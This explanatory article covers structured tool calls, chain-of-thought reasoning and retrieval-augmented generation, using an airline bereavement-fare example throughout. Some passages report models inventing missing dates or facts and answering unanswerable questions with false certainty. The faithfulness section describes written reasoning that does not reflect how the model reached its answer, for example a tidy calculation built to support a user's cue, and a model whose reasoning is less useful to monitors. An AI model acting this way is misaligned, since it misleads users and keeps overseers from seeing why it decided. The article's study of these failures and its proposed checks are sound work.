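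The airline's schema should therefore put the rule and the reasoning before the decision. Customers may prefer to read the decision first, but the software can reorder the fields for display.

### Forms and tool calls in a conversation

A tool call is structured output that software acts on, such as a request to submit a claim. The model may start the call before the user has given all the details. Suppose a traveller writes, "My grandmother died and I'd like to claim the discount", and the claims tool requires a ticket number and a return date. Once the model starts the call, the grammar won't let it finish without filling in both, even though the traveller has given neither. The claims system may reject an invented ticket number, but it will probably accept a plausible invented date.

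Verma's tests of tool calls show that a call in a valid format is often still wrong. Enforcing a schema raised the share of Qwen3-8B's calls in a valid format from 84.5% to 100%, but raised the share with the right tool and inputs only from 52% to 57.5%. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already wrote every call in a valid format, so the schema changed nothing, and only about 55% of their calls were correct. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) therefore scores the format and the values separately.

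Verma also gave the models requests that none of the available tools could handle. Qwen3-8B correctly made no call in 91.5% of cases, Llama in 79% and Mistral in only 46%, although Llama and Mistral had performed almost equally well when a call was needed. These are small models, and a request with missing details is a different problem from one that no tool fits. Still, a model that calls a tool when none applies is unlikely to stop and ask for a missing date.

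The developer can let the model choose between a tool call and an ordinary message, so that it can ask the traveller a question. But models seldom ask questions unprompted, so it is safer to have ordinary software check for missing details. If the return date is `null`, the program holds the claim back and asks, "When was your return flight?"

An invented date would pass that check because the field would not be empty. The schema could also require the model to quote the traveller's words next to each value, and the program could search the conversation for the quote. This would catch "3 May" if the traveller had never mentioned a date, but not a wrong date the model got by misreading "last Tuesday".

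## Does step-by-step reasoning make answers more accurate?

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In 2022, users had to ask for one in the prompt, but developers have since trained the leading models to write one by default. This reasoning makes models much better at calculation and logic. Its effect on factual questions is more mixed, and models trained to reason often give definite answers to questions that have no definite answer.

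### How the steps help

Suppose the airline's assistant has only the old policy in its context, which allows claims for 30 days after the return flight. A traveller who flew home on 17 May asks on 14 June whether there is still time. If the assistant has to begin its reply with "yes" or "no", it has to count the days in the single step that produces that word. With a chain of thought, it can write:

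1. May has 31 days, so 31 − 17 = 14 days passed in May.
2. Another 14 days passed in June, which makes 14 + 14 = 28.
3. 28 is less than 30, so the claim is in time.

Each line enters the context as soon as the model writes it. When the model reaches the second line, the first 14 is already there, so it only has to add the two numbers. The third line compares two numbers already in the text. The model also does more computation on a longer problem, because it runs once for every token it writes.

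Errors enter the context in the same way. If the model writes 31 − 17 = 24, it will probably go on to get 38 and reject the traveller's request. A chain with no errors in its steps can still start from a false premise. The count of 28 days is right, but the airline now requires customers to apply before departure, so the answer should have been "no".

### Worked examples and "Let's think step by step"

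Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight maths problems with written-out solutions at the start of the prompt. The model then wrote out its own steps for a new problem. This more than doubled the scores of the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM, then Google's largest model, on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems. The method worked only with models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when they gave only the answer.

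Wei and colleagues also tested which part of the chain mattered. The model did about as well as with no chain when it wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, or when it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Writing only an equation helped with problems of one or two steps but hardly at all on GSM8K, where part of the difficulty is turning the story into an equation. For these models, the gain therefore depended on the content of the steps and on writing them before the answer.

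Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found that the worked examples were optional. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, they added only "Let's think step by step" before the answer. This raised the score of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, but its score on a test of common sense fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

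Some of the apparent gains came from the format of the replies. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the score rose from 12.7% to 54.8% with step-by-step reasoning. Since guessing would give about 50%, the scoring software probably could not read most of the original replies. When Kojima and colleagues ended the prompt with "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it.

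### Voting over several chains

A model that draws its tokens at random can write a different chain each time. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used this variety. They sampled 40 chains for each question, extracted the final answer from each and chose the most common one. The method, self-consistency, added about as much to PaLM's score on GSM8K as some of the larger improvements in models did at the time:

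| PaLM's score on GSM8K | No reasoning | Chain of thought | Chain of thought and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples in the prompt | 12.5% | 43.0% | 70.1% |
| Eight examples in the prompt | 17.9% | 56.9% | 74.4% |

A vote helps only if the right answer is already the most likely one. Take a question with two possible answers and five independent samples, each of which is right with probability p. The majority is right if at least three samples are, which has the probability

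10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

This comes to 68% if p is 60%, and 32% if p is 40%. With 41 samples, the figures would be about 90% and 10%. Voting therefore makes a model more consistent on both questions but more accurate only on the first. If half of a company's questions were of each kind, average accuracy would stay at 50%, but customers who asked again would get the same answer more often. An assistant that usually states the old bereavement rule would state it even more often with voting.

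Voting raises maths scores so much because wrong answers in maths tend to differ from one another. If the right number comes up in 40% of samples and six wrong numbers in 10% each, the right one will usually win. Wang and colleagues built the method on this expectation. But a question about whether a claim is allowed has only one wrong answer, so all the errors fall on it. The method also needs short answers that software can count, and 40 samples take far more computation than one.

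### Which tasks benefit?

Most early studies of chain of thought tested it on maths. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and found that the benefit depended heavily on the task. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking a coin through several flips), 12.3 points on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without.

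Sprague and colleagues then tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions and found the same pattern. Step-by-step reasoning raised scores on GSM8K by up to 66.9 points, but made little or no difference on common sense, reading comprehension and language understanding. On MMLU, a large test of academic and professional knowledge, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign.

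Chain of thought mainly helped models carry out a calculation, and helped less with deciding which calculation to do. Ordinary software is even better at carrying out calculations. Models scored higher when they wrote a formal plan and a separate program solved it than when they did both themselves. The airline could let the model find the two dates in the traveller's message and have a standard date function count the days. A chain of thought would probably add little on a question such as whether "immediate family" includes a step-grandmother, unless the policy defines the term.

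### Models trained to reason

These results concern models that reason because a prompt asks them to. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train its o1 models to write a long chain of thought unprompted. In this kind of training, the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding problems, and training adjusts its weights to make the chains that led to correct answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), such models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

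*Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports that every frontier model now reasons and that small models have followed. Developers can usually set how much a model reasons. OpenAI's settings range from "none" to "max". The company charges for reasoning tokens as output, so a longer chain of reasoning costs more, and it also takes longer.

With reasoning models, "think step by step" is now mostly unnecessary and can lower performance. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, describes research in which such prompts significantly lowered reasoning models' performance on a range of tasks from cognitive psychology. The guide still recommends telling a model to "think hard" instead of letting it choose how long to think. On a counting task, ChatGPT-5 found the right number after about 400 seconds, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes thought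 only briefly and typically got it wrong. This is anecdotal evidence from one task, though intermediate steps should help with counting.

Several short answers can be a better use of tokens than one long chain of reasoning. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) had reasoning models skip their long chains and answer several times instead, which usually raised the chance that at least one answer was right for the same number of tokens. Someone still has to find the right answer, which is easy when software can check the answers but hard when a customer has asked about an ambiguous rule.

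### Can reasoning recover a missing fact?

Step-by-step reasoning can combine facts and help a model recall those stored in its weights during training, but it can't supply a fact that is in neither the weights nor the context. For example, an assistant can't deduce that an airline changed its policy last week unless its context includes that information.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the preceding passage, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band that first played at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they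 couldn't recall 25% to 33%. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so a model will have stored far fewer of an airline's own rules.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated why reasoning helps with questions that have no steps to work through, using models whose reasoning could be switched on and off. One experiment replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Its accuracy on 1,000 difficult factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Gemini apparently used the extra tokens for computation unrelated to the words. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made the results worse. Rows of dots had not helped in Wei and colleagues' 2022 experiments, but those tested older models on maths problems.

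The rest of the gain came from recalling related facts. When Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from a chain, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the others to the model with reasoning turned off, most of the benefit remained. Recalling one fact about a person seems to make the next easier to recall. But the model can also invent these facts, and chains with an invented fact were substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer.

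*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* separates knowledge from reasoning more directly, by giving models 2,925 questions that each depend on two facts and checking separately whether the model knows each fact. The table shows how often the models' answers were wrong.

| Model | Reasoning | All questions | Both facts known | One fact known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.9% |
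| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 2.6% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Low | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | High | 10.6% | 6.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.1% | 2.6% | 27.3% |

With more reasoning, Sonnet and DeepSeek made far fewer errors on questions for which they could recall both facts, but they were still wrong more than a quarter of the time when they could recall only one. Sonnet could also recall both facts for more questions at the high setting (2,523, against 2,233), which fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning aids recall. Gemini made so few errors at the low setting that more reasoning could not reduce them much.

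### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

The belief that reasoning makes models less truthful comes in large part from a result in OpenAI's (2025) system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time and o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. OpenAI has since withdrawn both models from production.

All three models reason, so the comparison can't show what reasoning itself does. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more correct claims as well as more false ones. The published scores bear this out:

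| PersonQA | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The last column assumes that both rates are shares of all the questions, as the totals on a companion test suggest. If so, o3 answered many questions that o1 left unanswered, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions. The smaller o4-mini gave fewer right answers than o1 and three times as many wrong ones. OpenAI attributed its poor result to smaller models having less world knowledge.

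Later tests varied the amount of reasoning within a single model, and most found little effect. In *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks models' statements against a reference model of a world, GPT-5.5 hallucinated 4.8% to 5.0% of the time at every reasoning setting, including none. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to about 8% with it. The increase was concentrated in questions about causes, where the rate rose from 19.7% to between 24% and 27%. An earlier study of 14 models, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), found no consistent change in most, though GPT-5 mini hallucinated more when it reasoned for longer. The study attributes such increases largely to models attempting more questions, which resembles the difference between o1 and o3.

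*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about things that do not exist. Reasoning models were more likely than other models to abstain when a question asked directly whether the thing existed, but they hallucinated substantially more when the question assumed that it did. A larger reasoning budget did not increase these hallucinations, which suggests that the problem comes more from how developers trained the models than from how long the models reason.

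Training may also reduce factual errors. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning reduces hallucination when it follows training on worked examples, but that either stage alone tends to increase it. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the improvement was especially large when Astra reasoned very little, so a newer model can be more accurate without reasoning for longer.

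The evidence for a general trade-off between better reasoning and factual reliability is weak. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources on this question and found no comparison that established, under matched conditions, that a particular method improved reasoning while making a model less factually reliable. Such a method may exist, but most published comparisons change several things at once, such as the model's size, training and willingness to answer.

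### Questions that have no answer

The evidence against reasoning models is stronger when the right response is to abstain. *AbstentionBench* contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, a dog owner asks how much medicine to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Others are maths and science problems from which the researchers deleted the information needed to solve them.

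The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Each pair therefore shared the same initial training. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning versions, and it fell even on maths and science, their strongest subjects. They often invented the missing information and then solved the problem. A larger token budget made s1.1 more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

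Two pairs of models are a small sample, and the model that judged whether an answer was an abstention agreed with human judges only 88% of the time. But later work supports the finding. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven reasoning models from six families and found that they tended to abstain less well than their ordinary counterparts. Their chains of thought were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The paper also found that training with a reward for efficient reasoning improves abstention.

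A likely cause is the reward used in training. On maths problems, a guess sometimes earns a reward, but "I don't know" never does unless the developer includes unanswerable problems. AbstentionBench examined Tülu, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded correct answers. The paper suggests that such rewards bias models towards definite answers.

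The reasoning chain or the model's internal state often contains some sign that information is missing. AbstentionBench found that the chains expressed more doubt than the final answers, which stayed definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but do not use it to abstain. The airline's assistant could therefore invent a missing return date even when no form requires one, and then count the days from it correctly.

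### Can a model check its own answer?

Some methods add a separate check after the first answer. In chain-of-verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to test its claims, answers those questions and then revises the draft. This can catch slips such as "31 − 17 = 24", because the model may well get the subtraction right when given it separately, just as it might in another sample.

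A check is less useful when the model lacks the information to tell a right answer from a wrong one. If the model rechecks its answer about the bereavement rule, it uses the same weights and the same outdated page, so it is likely to mark its own mistake as correct. This is why models correct themselves poorly without outside feedback.

A model's confidence in an answer also only weakly indicates whether the answer is right. Wang and colleagues tried weighting each chain's vote by the probability PaLM gave it. With the probabilities adjusted for length, this scored 74.1%, against 74.4% for a simple count, because PaLM gave right and wrong chains about the same probability. Newer models state their confidence in words or numbers, but *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that this does not reliably separate right answers from hallucinated ones across model families.

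Outside information makes checking more effective. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with a search engine to verify every fact in Gemini's chains. In a simulation, choosing chains without false facts improved the accuracy of the final answers. Other kinds of claims can be checked with a calculator, a code test or the current policy file. In the airline's case, a date function can confirm the 28 days, and a search of the current policy would show that it no longer includes the 30-day rule.

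### Does the written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

A written chain looks like an explanation, and staff at the airline might want to read it when a customer complains. But even a clear and correct chain may not reflect the process that produced the answer. Researchers call a chain faithful if it does.

Early results gave some reason to trust the written reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had led a Google model, LaMDA, to the right answer on GSM8K. The logic was sound in 48, and in the other two the model reached the right answer by coincidence. Reasoning written after the answer brought no benefit, so the models must have been using the steps they wrote. Even so, Wei and colleagues called it an open question how fully a chain describes the computation behind an answer.

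*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the written steps affect the answer. The experiment adds to the prompt a cue that suggests a particular answer, and estimates after each step how likely the model is to end with the answer it eventually gives. A step that matters should change this probability. Without the cue, the small model Qwen3-1.7B usually wrote at least one step that changed the probability by 0.1 or more. It gave the answer the cue suggests 37% of the time without the cue and 95% of the time with it. In one example with the cue, the probability stayed close to 1 from the beginning, so the model had in effect settled on the answer before it wrote any reasoning, and none of the steps mattered, including any that mentioned the cue.

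This result comes from one small model, and such strong cues are unusual. But a conversation can also contain cues, as when a traveller writes, "I'm sure I have 30 days." The assistant might then adopt the traveller's answer and produce a neat calculation to support it. Gekhman and colleagues' filler experiment gives another reason for caution, because part of the benefit of reasoning tokens may not depend on their content.

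Improving a model does not necessarily make its written reasoning more useful for detecting misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is substantially less useful for this than that of earlier models.

When a claim is disputed, the airline should therefore not treat the chain as a record of why the assistant made its decision. Staff can check the quoted rule, the dates and the arithmetic, and those checks are valid however the model reached its answer.

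## How does retrieval tie an answer to documents?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds relevant passages from a collection of documents to a model's context, so that the model can use facts missing from its weights. According to *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), RAG is still the dominant way to ground a model's answers in outside knowledge. The answer's quality depends heavily on the search, which can easily rank an outdated page above the current one.

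### Splitting and indexing the documents

A program first splits the documents into passages, often a few hundred words long. Short passages leave room for several in the context, and each covers only one or two topics. Suppose the airline's files contain these three:

| Passage | Text |
|---|---|
| Current policy | "Customers must apply for a bereavement fare before departure. We do not accept requests after travel." |
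| Old policy | "Customers may claim the bereavement discount up to 30 days after the return flight." |
| Student fares | "Students may claim their discount up to 60 days after the flight." |

The program then builds an index so that it doesn't have to read every passage for every question. An index for matching by words lists the passages that contain each word. An index for matching by meaning stores a vector for each passage.

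The system can use the traveller's question, "Can I claim the bereavement discount after my flight?", unchanged as the search query. A later message such as "And after the flight?" would match almost any page about flights, so many systems have a language model rewrite it as a complete question before searching.

### Matching by words

The standard formula for matching by words is BM25, which dates from the 1990s. It adds up a score for each word w that the query and the passage share:

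score = Σ IDF(w) × f(w) × (k + 1) / (f(w) + k × (1 − b + b × L / M))

Here f(w) is the number of times the word w occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and M is the average length of all passages. IDF(w), the inverse document frequency, is larger for words that few passages contain, so "bereavement" counts for more than "flight". The constant k limits how much a passage gains by repeating a word, and b sets the penalty for long passages.

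The old policy shares "claim", "bereavement", "discount" and "flight" with the question, not counting common words such as "after". The current policy shares only "bereavement". The student page shares three words, so it may outrank the current policy even though it is about a different fare.

### Matching by meaning

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. "Apply for a bereavement fare" and "claim the bereavement discount" should therefore end up close together although they have only one important word in common. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

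cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in the same position in the two vectors and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. Two vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers with no readable meaning. Suppose instead that a vector has only three, which measure how much a text is about bereavement, claiming after a flight, and applying before one. The traveller's question has the vector (1, 1, 0).

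| Passage | Vector | Cosine similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | (3, 2, 0) | 5 / (√2 × √13) = 0.98 |
| Current policy | (3, 2, 1) | 5 / (√2 × √14) = 0.94 |
| Student fares | (0, 3, 0) | 3 / (√2 × 3) = 0.71 |

The old policy ranks first because it is about exactly what the traveller asked. The current policy scores slightly lower because it also covers applying before departure, which the traveller didn't mention, even though that rule decides the case.

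Neither method is better on every question. For *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) wrote 50,000 short texts about what people like and asked questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two correct texts. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct texts among their top 100 results, while BM25 was nearly perfect. When they replaced the things people liked with synonyms in a 46-text version, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and the Qwen3 embedding model's fell by 38.9%.

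Part of the problem is mathematical. For some query to retrieve every possible set of k passages out of n, with a clear gap in score between the chosen passages and the rest, the vectors need a minimum number of dimensions d:

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

C(n, k) is the number of possible sets, and γ is half the required gap. With a million passages and a gap of 0.2, sets of 100 need at least 425 dimensions and sets of 1,000 need at least 3,296. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions. This limit matters little to an airline whose customers usually need one or two passages. The limit also can't fully explain the poor scores, because the models still failed on the 46-text version, which needs no more than 12 dimensions.

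### Reranking

An embedding model must compress each passage into a vector before anyone asks a question. A reranker reads the question and the passage together, which is slower, so developers usually apply it only to the best results of the first search. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 texts and 1,000 questions at once, and it found the correct texts for every question. The best embedding model placed fewer than 60% of the correct texts in its top two results.

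Search results can improve much more than the answers based on them. In *When to use Graphs in RAG*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked simple factual questions about old novels. With reranking, the search found 83% of the necessary evidence, up from 61%, but answer accuracy rose only from 58.8% to 60.9%.

### Old and new versions of the same rule

The airline's problem is common. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions are almost equally similar to the question. A high similarity score means that two texts are related, but according to *TEMPS* (2026), it doesn't imply that they agree about time.

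One remedy is to include a passage's age in its score. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) combines similarity with a recency value that halves after a fixed period:

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × 0.5^(age / half-life)

Suppose the half-life is one year, the old policy is three years old, the current one is a year old, and the airline updated its student page today.

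| Passage | Similarity | Recency | Score if α = 0.8 | Score if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.98 | 0.125 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Current policy | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Student fares | 0.71 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

A small weight on recency puts the current policy first, but a larger one moves the student page above it. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) similarly warns that sorting results by date can put less relevant ones first.

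Recording which page replaces which is safer. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) proposes that a new fact should replace an old one when both concern the same property of the same thing, regardless of how similar their wording is. The airline would then keep only one entry for the bereavement claim deadline. According to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings*, VersionRAG, a system that tracks document versions, answered 90% of questions correctly on a test of such changes, compared with 58% for plain retrieval.

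### Placing the passages and citing them

The software pastes the best passages into the context, each with a label, and the prompt instructs the model to answer from those passages and cite the label after each claim. If the current policy is among the passages, the reply might be: "No. You have to apply before departure (Bereavement fares, current policy)." The website can turn the label into a link.

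A label on an outdated document should state when its rule stopped applying. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which an official answer had changed. A single outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it. In a separate test of 50 changes, they gave four open models a document containing the old rule, with the question dated before or after the change. The dates alone made little difference to the answers. When the text also stated when the old rule stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the layout. "Valid until 28 February" is therefore a much better label than "published in 2023", though if nobody needs the page, deleting it from the index is better still.

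### The original formulation

The name RAG comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who treated the search and the answer as one probability model:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) × p(y|x, z)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer and z is a passage. The sum runs over the few passages that the search ranks highest.

- p(z|x) is the weight that the retriever (the search component) gives to a passage. It is proportional to e raised to the power d(z) · q(x), where d(z) and q(x) are the vectors of the passage and the question.
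- p(y|x, z) is the probability that the generator (the language model) gives to the answer after reading the question and that one passage.

Suppose the retriever gives the old policy a weight of 0.5, the current policy 0.4 and the student page 0.1. The generator gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 after reading the old policy, 0.05 after the current one and 0.7 after the student page. The total probability of "yes" is

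0.5 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.565

The wrong answer is more likely than the right one, even though the generator reads both versions of the policy almost perfectly. A second variant of the model sums over the passages separately for each token of the answer, so one answer can combine several passages.

Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and trained the retriever and generator on pairs of questions and answers, without labelling the right passage for each question. Training minimised −log p(y|x), which trained the retriever to give more weight to passages that make the correct answer more likely. They kept the passage vectors fixed because recomputing them during training would have taken a lot of computation. On Natural Questions, a set of general factual questions, the system gave exactly the right answer 44.0% of the time with the trained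 retriever and 31.8% with BM25. BM25 did slightly better on FEVER, which tests claim checking, perhaps because those claims are mostly about named people and things.

In most of today's systems, a developer chooses an embedding model and a language model separately rather than training them together, and the software pastes several passages into one context. The language model can then compare the old and current policies, which the 2020 generator couldn't do because it read one passage at a time. But the answer is no longer a weighted sum, so the retriever's scores don't directly control how much each passage affects it.

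### Which advantages follow from the design?

Changing the index changes what the model reads, but it may not change its answers. Lewis and colleagues tested this by asking about 82 political offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018. With an index from the right year, their system named 68% to 70% of the leaders correctly. With the wrong year's index, it named 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 ones. The answers therefore largely followed the index.

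*When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) notes that a model can use private documents, such as an airline's internal rules, without being trained on them, which follows from how retrieval is designed. The developer still has to make sure that the search doesn't return another customer's booking.

The software keeps track of which passages it gave the model, so a reader can open them to check the citations. But a cited passage may not support the claim beside it, and the model may not have used it at all. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Those answers were probably not grounded in the passages. This figure doesn't measure how often citations fail in deployed products, which requires separate testing.

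A developer can update the system's knowledge by editing the index, without retraining the model, according to *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025). If one page changes, the developer computes a few new vectors. But every question requires a search and a longer context, so the total computation saved depends on how often the documents change and how many questions people ask.

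Developers also often claim that retrieval reduces false statements, but this has to be measured for each system. In a test by Lewis and colleagues, people compared pairs of quiz clues, one written with retrieval and one without. They judged the clue written with retrieval more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other more factual in 7.1%, though the models were tiny by today's standards.

### Hybrid search, added context and graphs

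Hybrid search runs BM25 and an embedding search together and merges the two rankings. It can find both an exact fare code and a paraphrase of a rule. It wouldn't solve the airline's problem, because both methods rank the old policy first.

Another variant adds context to each passage before indexing it. If splitting a document separates "Customers must apply before departure" from its heading, the passage no longer shows which fare it concerns. A language model can write a line such as "From the bereavement policy, in force since 1 March", and the program indexes the passage with that line attached. Both kinds of search can then use the added words, and the model that answers receives them too.

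Graph-based retrieval starts by extracting people, things and events from the documents and recording how they are connected. The search finds the items in the question and follows their connections to related passages, which may share no words with the question. Xiang and colleagues compared this with plain retrieval on questions about novels, using GPT-4o mini:

| Accuracy | Plain retrieval with reranking | HippoRAG2 (graph) | Microsoft GraphRAG |
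|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 60.9% | 60.1% | 49.3% |
| Complex reasoning | 42.9% | 53.4% | 50.9% |
| Summaries | 51.3% | 64.1% | 64.4% |

The graphs helped when an answer depended on several connected facts, but not when it required only simple facts. The advantage was smaller on medical guidelines, where HippoRAG2 led by only 3 points on complex reasoning and trailed by almost 3 on summaries. On the novels, plain retrieval averaged 879 tokens per question, HippoRAG2 averaged 1,008, and Microsoft's system averaged at least 38,700.

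Following connections can also bring in irrelevant text. *LinearRAG* (2025) gives the example of a question about the effects of climate change that leads to passages on economic policy. In its tests, the text retrieved by two graph methods scored 37% to 55% for relevance, compared with 63% for plain retrieval. A traveller's question about a deadline probably doesn't need a graph, but a question about how a missed connection affects three separate tickets might.

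*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* cites controlled comparisons in which a single well-tuned search performed as well as elaborate multi-stage systems that used the same number of tokens.

### Why not supply the whole document?

Leading models can now accept about a million tokens, enough for several long books, so a developer can often skip the search and paste in all the documents. This removes the risk that the search misses a passage, but the model still has to find the right part itself. *SCOUT* (2026) notes that models almost always find a single planted sentence in a long text, but in other tests their performance drops sharply beyond 100,000 tokens when the key information is only implied.

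Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, compared the approaches on 1,124 questions about 103 novels. Plain retrieval supplied the three best passages of 512 tokens each. In a second set-up, the model could search up to eight times. These are the results for three models with million-token contexts:

| Model | One search | Repeated searches | Whole novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
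| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |

When the novel fitted in the context, supplying all of it beat a single search by 10.9 points and repeated searches by 4.4, averaged across all the models. The single search was at a severe disadvantage because it supplied only about 1,500 tokens of a book that often ran to more than 250,000. But GPT-4.1 mini gained almost nothing from being given the whole book, so the benefit depends on how well a model handles long texts.

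Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to the airline's in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*. They put 162 questions about safety manuals for three factory machines to GPT-5.4 mini and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. With all the manuals in the context, 73.1% of the answers were correct, compared with 65.4% for an embedding search and about 61% for a keyword search. The full manuals took about 248,000 input tokens per question and the embedding search about 8,400. At the study's average costs, 10,000 questions a day would cost about $1,180 with the full manuals and $45 with the embedding search, a 26-fold difference. There was no significant difference in speed.

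Hamilton and colleagues also found that the automatic judge sometimes marked "I cannot determine this from the manual" as wrong when the manual didn't contain the answer. The scores therefore understate how often each system responded correctly.

Other comparisons favour retrieval for some tasks. *LaRA* (2025) tested eleven models on 2,326 cases and found that whether retrieval or a long context worked better depended on the model, text length, task and search quality. *Route Before Retrieve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on this and similar tests to conclude that long contexts suit comparisons and complex reasoning, while retrieval suits looking up facts and makes it easier for a model to abstain. It also recommends retrieval for loosely structured texts such as novels, which conflicts with Du and colleagues' results. Differences between the models may explain the conflict, since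 *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) reports that open models tend to gain more from retrieval and commercial ones from the full text.

A system can also combine retrieval with supplying the full text. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024) found that the two approaches gave the same answer to most questions, including many of the same wrong answers. It therefore tried retrieval first and supplied the full text only when the model judged the question unanswerable from the retrieved passages. This was nearly as accurate as always supplying the full text and used far fewer tokens. But if the model misreads an outdated passage and judges the question answerable, it won't receive the full text. Chen and colleagues instead have a model choose the approach before any search, based on the question and details such as the document's type and length. When the model had one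 attempt, giving it guidelines for choosing raised the share of correct choices from about 53% to 70%.

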